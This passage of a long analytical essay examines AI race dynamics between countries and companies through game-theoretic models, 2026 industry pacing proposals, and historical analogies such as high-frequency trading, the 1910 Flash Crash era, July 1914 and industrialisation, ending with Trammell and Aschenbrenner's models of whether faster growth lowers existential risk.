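In the example, this is 67% if the extra danger reduces the payoff by 30, but only 10% if the reduction is 200. Tan's payoffs give a similar result if there is some chance that nobody deploys when a country waits. With V at 60, waiting is better if that chance exceeds 40% when D is 100, or 4% when D is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe is therefore irrelevant only if the rival is certain to go ahead. When the stakes are very high, even a small chance that both sides will hold back can make waiting rational.

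The required confidence may still be hard to reach. If V keeps rising, each country has more reason to expect the other to deploy eventually. Nobody has measured A, B, c or x, and the RAND model assumes that both countries agree on their values. If one government puts the danger at 200 and the other puts it at 10, the first can't rely on the second to hold back.

### What faster growth would add

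Tan's model includes a growth rate for AI capabilities, but that rate doesn't affect the thresholds for deployment. The RAND model has no growth rate, so the two models' implications for general acceleration have to be inferred. The most direct link is through x, the chance that a cautious country still gets to AGI first. When growth is faster, each month of restraint puts a country further behind. If x fell from 25% to 10% while the prize and the danger stayed the same, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 20 to 32, and an extra danger that lowers the payoff by 30 would no longer deter anyone.

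Faster change would also leave less time to reach an agreement. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, each country earns returns from ordinary AI. The countries can expect nine years of these returns if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, but only one year if the chance is 50%.

The time left before AGI makes a large difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint depends on what the countries earn in the meantime. In the example where the extra danger amounts to a loss of 10, restraint is stable with AGI about ten years away if mutual caution earns a country at least 1.1 more per year than accelerating alone. With AGI about two years away, mutual caution must earn it at least 10 more per year. These figures come from the model, which doesn't show that a general acceleration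 would bring AGI closer. Where the danger already outweighs the advantage, an earlier arrival doesn't weaken restraint in this way.

Information about rivals would also go out of date sooner. Six months after an intelligence report, a rival that grows by 2% a year is about 1% larger than reported, while one that doubles every quarter is four times as large. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If a company's own evaluators struggle to tell what its models can do, foreign inspectors will probably find it harder still, which would make it difficult to be even modestly confident in a rival's restraint.

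Faster growth would also make the race easier to leave in some ways. Suppose V grows at the same rate as the economy. In the example, V would take about 90 years to pass through the suicide region, from 20 to 120, at 2% growth a year, but only about seven years at 30%. An agreement not to deploy would therefore have to last for much less time, though governments would also have much less time to negotiate it. AI could also help with monitoring, since automated inspectors could keep up with automated laboratories if both sides trusted the inspectors.

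### Does racing serve the racer?

The fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is good for them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull in wooden horses before their enemies do, when each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. That other cities are pulling in horses is, by itself, a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

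Grace objects when people cite the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, or to dismiss coordination on the grounds that rivals have too much to gain from winning. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the racers' own interest, and Grace thinks that is far from clear.

This challenges a simplification in the models. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so a country never adds to a danger its rival has already created. But suppose the rival will deploy anyway, and a second system has its own independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance then rises from 50% to 75%. If D is 100 and V is 60, this adds 25 to each country's expected loss, more than the 20 a country gains by going first. A selfish country would then do better not to deploy.

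The argument is weaker if the first working system could stop all later ones, because then only the first one would matter. It is also weaker if a country has good reason to trust its own system more than its rival's. Grace doesn't try to settle whether the systems are dangerous.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, reaches a similar conclusion with game theory. It summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, who find that racing to superintelligence is not always a country's best strategy and that a moratorium can be in the country's own interest under certain conditions. The essay treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

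### What countries could lose by racing

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a country that starts a race with a rival might lose it, provoke a war, or help create an AI that no human controls.

A war could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a government that felt it was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries might both believe they would win. And if one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last danger, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States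 and China have nuclear weapons. But the temptation to attack would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

A race increases the danger of losing control because unsafe AGI is quicker to build than safe AGI. It diverts time and money from safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for scientists in different countries to work together and for the public to debate the risks.

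In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same danger to argue for racing. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. A country two years ahead, for instance, could pause for a year and still be first. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China wouldn't attack before America finished, and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The lead might also shrink if trying to build it made the rival speed up.

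They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither country's AI programme shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is trying to get there first. The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. This evidence is public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. But if they are right, Tan is wrong, at least for now, to assume that a rival is already racing. American behaviour could change that, because China may feel forced to compete if it believes that America is racing.

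Countries could also make the race less dangerous without leaving it. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share AI safety methods. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Tan's model, sharing safety methods would raise p for both countries. If p rose from 50% to 90% with D at 100, the suicide region would shrink from 20–120 to 11–22.

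### Attempts to hold back in 2026

The leading AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made that month. At about the same time, President Trump insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

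OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later suggested a way for companies to slow down together. Each would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its makers train it for particular tasks. Companies rarely share their loss figures, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

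Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably keep its loss above the agreed limit and still make its models much more capable through this training.

Limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models would avoid this problem, but it would require deciding which work the limit should cover. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. The simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does, would be hard to evade but would also restrict safety research. If the rule exempted safety research, companies would have a reason to relabel other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition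 that counts too much over one that counts too little.

Rivals also need to see whether a company keeps its promises. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports the share of its AI research that AI carries out, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Abraham and colleagues consider this kind of checking necessary for cooperation. But one company's openness isn't enough, because each competitor needs to be confident about the others.

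Legislation could bind every company in a country at once. In November, Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Under a national law, careful companies would no longer have to fear being overtaken by domestic rivals, but they would still have to fear foreign ones.

There is some evidence that companies can hold back on their own. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work, and that it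 may hold back again even when this costs it money. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The delay contradicts the strongest version of the claim that nobody can slow down, but a leading company loses little from a short delay compared with one that lets a rival pull ahead. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. A company can also stop releasing models without leaving the race, since it can use its best models internally to speed up its research. Rivals would then know even less about how far ahead it was. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

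It would be a much better test if one company stopped at an agreed limit while a competitor went past it. If the first company stayed at the limit for many months, Tan's model would look too pessimistic, at least for companies. If it soon followed its competitor, the result would fit both models, since each predicts that a country races once its rival does.

Many experts regard the race as one of the worst AI risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competition between developers or countries tied for the highest expected severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less than extinction.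 With practical safeguards in place, competition was not among the five risks that still had a chance above 10%. But the experts were asked to assume that companies and governments would adopt those safeguards, and a race makes that difficult.

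## What happened in earlier races for speed?

Nobody has measured the payoffs in an AI race, but stock exchanges have recorded the race for speed among high-frequency traders to within a millionth of a second. These firms use computers to buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second. Much of their competition is over price differences that many firms notice at once but only the fastest can exploit.

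### Less time to win the same prize

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One trades in Chicago and the other around New York. Over an hour their prices move almost identically. But when the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is out of date for a moment, and a fast trader can buy in one place and sell in the other for a nearly certain profit.

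The median trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition normally reduces such profits, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, so the extra speed affected who made the money but not how much was available. The opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth about $75 million a year.

Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster still.

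The prize remains because exchanges handle orders one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms are watching a stock, and one has offered to sell at a price that news has just made too low. That firm tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy. If each is equally likely to be first, the seller succeeds only one time in ten, however fast they all are. To cover its losses, the firm has to leave a wider gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, and ordinary investors pay for that gap. In the paper's model, firms keep joining the race until their total spending on speed equals the whole prize.

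### What the races cost

Ordinary market data record trades but not failed attempts to trade, so nobody could see most of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including the failed attempts. The data covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages.

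An event counted as a race when at least two traders went for the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The traders also had to act so close together in time that none could have been reacting to another.

| Races in the 100 largest companies' shares, except where noted | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Median time between the first success and the first failure (all companies) | 46 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
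| Mean time between them (all companies) | 79 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |

The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels at most three kilometres in that time. In about 4% of races the slower message won, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races.

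The sums add up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to roughly $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), though nine weeks of data from one exchange is little evidence for a global figure. They estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Even so, the races cost only about £5 for every £100,000 traded, too little for most households to notice.

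The move from human traders to computers also made trading much cheaper overall, but most of that gain came by the mid-2000s. Firms kept paying for more speed long after it had stopped helping investors much. This wastes $5 billion a year, which is far too little to be a catastrophe.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the same markets briefly stopped working. Share prices were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis when a mutual fund company set a computer program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official inquiry by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, reconstructed what followed.

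| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange automatically stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon begins to recover |
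| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The company had set its program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the first contracts and then traded them quickly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same number by the same company had taken more than five hours.

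*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, reports that the number of contracts people were offering to buy fell from about 100,000 in the morning to about 1,000. Trading firms told the investigators that they had pulled out because prices were moving too fast, and that they couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a fault in the data. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of America's largest companies, were down 23% at one point. Berman calculated that $25 million from buyers would have stopped the fall there, but nobody came forward, and a minute later the shares were down 36%.

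Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. But the main indices closed only about 3% below the previous day's level, and that evening the exchanges cancelled every trade at a price 60% or more away from normal.

Researchers dispute how much of this was due to speed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders behaved the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. They and the slower intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. A review of the research, *What do we know about high frequency trading*, points out that human dealers were similarly overwhelmed in 1962 and 1987, and concludes that fast trading is not unusually destabilising.

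Speed did shorten the crash. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost 23% in a day and took nearly two years to regain its earlier level. In 2010 the collapse and most of the recovery took about half an hour. The comparison is loose, because investors in 1987 may have had better reasons to think shares were overpriced.

Understanding the crash took much longer. Berman's colleagues needed three months just to put the share data into one database, and the final report came out almost five months after the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader whom the inquiry had not identified, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. The next year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

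### Pauses, delays and auctions

Before the crash, many trading firms had their own automatic pauses. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms stopped at once, nobody was left to buy. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting.

The SEC and the exchanges replaced this with a circuit breaker that required all American markets to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule took effect for S&P 500 companies in June 2010, five weeks after the crash, and regulators later replaced it with moving price limits. They also revised the circuit breaker for the whole market, which had not gone off during the crash. It now stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. It did so four times in March 2020. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), by the securities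 industry's trade association, SIFMA, notes that markets stayed open and functioning through that far longer period of turmoil.

Circuit breakers have also caused problems. On the morning of 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of many shares in New York. Funds that held those shares were already trading, but investors had no current share prices with which to value the funds. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 19% of such funds fell by at least 20%, and the falls set off 1,278 more trading halts. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. An SEC staff analysis, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the official index still used the previous day's prices for shares that had not opened, and so probably understated the fall.

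A trading pause can stop a crash, but it doesn't end the race for speed. Some exchanges try to end it by deliberately delaying orders. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 61-kilometre coil of fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Meanwhile, IEX updates certain orders whose price depends on the rest of the market, so a fast trader can't trade against them at an outdated price. If IEX delayed its own updates equally, the same race would take place 350 microseconds later.

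The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, but in 2020 it rejected another exchange's plan to delay only the orders that accept somebody else's offer. Aquilina and colleagues found that regulators did not broadly agree about what to do.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a larger change, in which exchanges would collect orders for a short period, such as a second, and then trade them all at a single price. With an auction every second, a firm that is 100 microseconds faster than another benefits only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the auction, which happens one time in 10,000. Even then, firms that want the same share have to outbid one another, so the first to arrive can no longer buy it cheaply at an old price. In a letter to the CFTC, they also argue that auctions would make small flash crashes less likely.

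The five-second stop in 2010 worked much like this. Traders could place, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded until the exchange held an auction to find a new price. This is the best evidence that a very short break can help, though a single case can't show that prices would have kept falling without the stop.

Few markets have adopted auctions for most of their trading. Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Combat HFT* mentions an auction with random timing on Turquoise, a trading platform of the London Stock Exchange. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long held an auction every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

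### Why no firm could end the race alone

Suppose two trading firms compete for a prize of 100, and the latest equipment costs each of them 20. If neither buys it, they split the prize and get 50 each. If both buy it, they still split the prize but are left with only 30 each. If only one buys it, that firm gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore buy, as in the prisoner's dilemma between countries.

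An exchange could change the rules for everyone who trades on it, but it has little reason to. In 2019, when Budish, Lee and Shim wrote *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, all 13 American stock exchanges handled orders continuously. The published version, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024), explains that competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges make their profits by selling speed, for instance through faster data and space for traders' computers beside their own. An exchange would lose that income if it changed its rules to make speed worthless.

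This left the regulators, who could stop trading on every exchange at once, so no firm lost business to a rival by pausing. They used that power against crashes, and it also helped that the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards. But the regulators mostly left the race itself alone, and by 2021 firms were measuring their advantages in billionths of a second. A race can therefore become much safer without becoming any slower, if somebody has authority over everyone in it and knows what to measure.

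### The timetables of July 1914

Europe's governments had no such authority above them in the summer of 1914. Their armies relied on reservists, who had to travel to the border on thousands of trains under plans that took years to prepare. An army that started late might still be getting off its trains when the enemy attacked. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned ministers on 31 July that every day of delay would mean giving up 15 to 20 kilometres of French territory.

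Germany's plan was the most rigid. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France first while Russia was still assembling its army. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, the German generals saw that they were running out of time. Their own mobilisation included an almost immediate attack through Belgium, so Germany could not carry it out without going to war.

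The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded in *The First World War* (1963) that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". The most famous evidence comes from Berlin on 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II, believing that Britain might keep France out of the war, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued more broadly in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that leaders wrongly believed whoever attacked first would have a great advantage, which gave them reasons to mobilise early and keep their plans secret.

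Marc Trachtenberg rejects this account in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He argues that political leaders understood that mobilisation would probably mean war and ordered it anyway. Russia's foreign minister supported the order because he had come to think war unavoidable, not because the generals had tricked him. The German historian Fritz Fischer went further and argued that Germany's leaders deliberately risked a great war to gain power in Europe, in which case slower trains would have done little to prevent it.

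Other details count against Taylor. The tsar cancelled general mobilisation on 29 July, a day before he finally approved it. France kept its troops about ten kilometres from the border to avoid incidents, despite the military cost. After the war, the general who had run Germany's military railways insisted that he could have turned much of the army east. Governments could evidently interrupt the timetables when they wanted to.

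Trachtenberg's view seems stronger on why the war began, but the timetables clearly affected how far it spread. Because Germany had no usable plan for fighting Russia alone, a quarrel over Serbia led within days to an invasion of Belgium, which brought Britain in.

Railways also did harm over a longer period. Russia was building new lines with French loans, and German generals expected it to mobilise so quickly by about 1917 that Germany's war plan would no longer work. Some of them therefore preferred to fight sooner rather than later. This pressure came from how fast they expected things to change over several years, and it would have existed even if diplomats had had months to resolve the crisis.

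Only 12 days passed between Austria's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days and ended in peace, so the time available can't by itself explain the outcome. On 26 July Britain proposed a conference of four powers, which might have paused the escalation, but Germany refused and nobody could make it attend.

### Two centuries of faster growth

The Industrial Revolution and what followed are the broadest precedent for a general acceleration. These are the economist Angus Maddison's world estimates from *The World Economy* (2001), with the doubling time each implies.

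| Period | Yearly growth of world output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 217 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.9% | 38 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 1998 | 3.0% | 23 years |

The figures before 1820 are rough, but growth clearly became about ten times as fast. People became far richer and lived much longer, and most countries built schools, sewers, police forces and pension systems that had barely existed before. Someone in 1800 who heard a forecast of this speed-up might have expected society to collapse.

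Society adjusted slowly to industrialization, and many people did badly in the meantime. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Steamboat boilers were exploding on American rivers by the 1810s, but Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one, with federal inspectors and licensed engineers, only in 1852. The delay was tolerable because each explosion killed at most the people on and around one boat.

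Industry also made war more destructive. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity. But wars in societies without much industry could also kill huge numbers of people. Perhaps 20 million died in China's Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864. Nuclear weapons were a clearer break with the past, because they made it possible to destroy whole countries in a few hours.

Nuclear weapons also came out of a race. American and British scientists hurried to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would get there first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. The project continued, and the race that began with fear of Germany became an arms race with the Soviet Union.

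None of this separates the effect of speed from the effect of better technology. If growth had stayed at 1% a year, physicists would probably still have discovered fission, only later. The precedent shows that industrial societies can produce weapons that could destroy them, but not that they would have been safer if they had developed more slowly.

### How much does survival prove?

Humanity has already lived through one great acceleration over the past two centuries, which is some reassurance, but the relevant record for existential risk begins only in 1945, because nobody had the means to threaten all of humanity before then. If the yearly risk since then had been 0.1%, the chance of surviving 81 years would be 92%. At 1% it would be 44%, and at 3% about 9%. Survival is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, but much weaker evidence against 1%, because survival is only about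 twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe.

Survival may be even weaker evidence than this, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the yearly risk was high or low. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of events that would have prevented them from existing. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias in using the historical record to estimate these risks. If Thomas is right, the percentages above stand, but they are still weak evidence.

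We can learn more from near misses than from survival alone, because people live to describe them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide and correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Historians can't say how close this came to war, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

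Faster change would also be outside past experience. Societies, like salt marshes, may be able to adapt only up to a critical rate of change, so their success at 3% growth is a poor guide to how they would handle 30%. After 1800, the growth rate took about 150 years to rise tenfold. Five or six generations grew up in that time, and many of the people who adapted best were young enough to take the new conditions for granted. If the next tenfold rise took ten years, the same officials, judges and generals would have to deal with all of it.

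## Could going faster lower the total risk?

History can't show whether a slower path would have been safer, so economists have tried to answer the question with models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most detailed case for going faster. They conclude that people who care about humanity's long-run survival should often welcome faster technological progress, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

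### Less time at each level of technology

Their simplest model assumes that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology brings dangers, such as engineered viruses, and protections, such as vaccines. The world passes through the same levels in the same order at any growth rate, so the growth rate only affects how long each one lasts.

Suppose three stages lie ahead, after which the world is safe.

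| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Risk if each stage takes 50 years | Risk if each stage takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising danger | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Greatest danger | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Growing safety | 0.05% | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Cumulative risk | | 0.225 | 0.1125 |
| Chance of survival | | 80% | 89% |

The general result works the same way. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and v(A) the speed at which A is rising. Getting from A to A + dA takes dA/v(A) years, which adds δ(A) × dA/v(A) to the cumulative risk. Adding up all the levels gives

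X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA, from today's level upwards

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster at any level lowers X. This is true even where the hazard rate is rising, because the world would have to pass through those dangerous levels anyway.

If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. A permanent one might make X finite. In this model, acceleration either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged.

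But the acceleration has to last. If technology jumps ahead for a year and then falls back to its old path, the world faces a year of extra danger and still has to go through the same levels of technology later.

Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

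### Why a richer world might buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect technology to make the world safer eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, an idealised government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. It might ban a dangerous production process or pay for a system that detects pandemics early. The hazard rate is then

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

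Here A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they actually consume. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much danger new technology adds, and β (beta) measures how much the danger falls when people consume a smaller share.

In this model, the hazard rate can rise and then fall even if every new technology adds danger. While people are poor, they accept the risks because extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As they get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from consuming more, so they spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

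Whether the hazard rate falls quickly enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2. But a 1% rise in consumption is twice as many dollars after the doubling, so its value stays the same when γ is 1, falls by 29% when γ is 1.5, and halves when γ is 2.

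The planner gives up consumption until the benefit of the last 1% equals the expected harm from the danger it would add. That harm is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of humanity's future. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, however rich people are, so the value of the future is limited too. As people get richer, the benefit of the last 1% of consumption keeps shrinking while the future remains about as valuable. To keep the benefit and the harm equal, the planner has to reduce the hazard rate towards zero.

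If γ is exactly 1, the value of the future keeps rising and the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time that has passed. The hazard rate summed over all time is then infinite, so catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a level above zero, so catastrophe is again certain, and faster growth can bring it forward. Standard macroeconomic estimates of γ are between 1 and 2, but economists derive them from ordinary choices, such as how much people save, not from choices about human extinction.

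The result also requires β to be greater than α. Otherwise, people couldn't reduce the hazard rate even by keeping their consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

### What a ten-year leap would do

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, around when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows at 2% a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. They choose the remaining parameters so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

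Now suppose technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead, and safety policy with it. The world skips ten years of risk:

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt from 0 to 10 = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

Lowering X by 0.011 multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. The chance therefore rises from 65% to about 65.7%.

The people alive at the time would face more risk, however. The hazard rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.12% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next 20 years would rise from 2.4% to 3.0%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides that this reverses a common assumption. In their model, concern for the near future is a reason to slow technology down, and concern for the distant future is a reason to speed it up.

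A leap of ten years is small compared with the centuries of danger in the simulation. After its peak, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, which means it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. A permanent acceleration therefore helps much more. If the growth rate doubled permanently, the world would spend half as long at every level, and the chance of survival would rise to at least 81%. If growth became ten times as fast, the chance of survival would rise to at least 96%.

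If people expect fast growth, they expect a better future, so they also have more reason to adopt policies that protect it now. These policies lower the hazard rate even before the growth arrives.

Slow growth, by contrast, can make catastrophe certain. If technology improved by the same absolute amount every year, people would get richer too slowly for the hazard rate to fall fast enough. With the simulation's parameter values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

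### When each new technology carries its own risk

The results so far are for dangers that come from having a technology. If the danger comes from introducing one (a transition risk), the effect of speed depends on the exponent ζ, which measures how steeply the yearly danger rises with the pace of development. The middle column of the table shows the effect if safety policy doesn't change. The right-hand column shows the effect of a brief acceleration when society is already making sacrifices for safety, using the simulation's values for β and γ.

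| ζ | Total risk when speed doubles, without a policy response | Total risk when speed doubles, with the best policy response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 times | 0.50 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 0.54 times |
| 1 | No change | 0.57 times |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 0.62 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 0.66 times |

Without a policy response, speed itself makes catastrophe more likely only if ζ is above 1, and the value of ζ matters more when the acceleration is larger. A stretch of development that carries a 10% chance of catastrophe at today's pace would carry a 28% chance at ten times the pace if ζ is 1.5, but only about 3% if ζ is 0.5.

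The policy response makes such a large difference because the planner can protect against several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing waste water for new diseases. One monitoring programme covers every laboratory, so it does more good when more laboratories are working. With the simulation's numbers, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 5. But many precautions, such as safety equipment, protect only one laboratory, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates the benefit.

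Timing also limits the benefit. In the simulation, people make no sacrifices for safety until the hazard rate peaks, about 25 years from now. Before then, speed raises transition risk whenever ζ is above 1, just as it does without any policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this complete lack of early precautions an unattractive feature of the model and explain how to remove it. But if safety efforts are still weak when growth accelerates, the middle column may be more accurate.

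A single value of ζ may also be misleading. Suppose that each new technology is dangerous only until the agency that can decide 12 cases a year has dealt with it. The risk per technology is then proportional to the waiting time. If cases rise from 3 a year to 6, the wait gets 1.5 times as long. If they rise from 5.5 to 11, it gets 6.5 times as long. The second doubling does far more harm because it brings the agency close to its limit. Small accelerations could look almost harmless, so we could learn little from them about a large one.

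### Jones's Russian roulette

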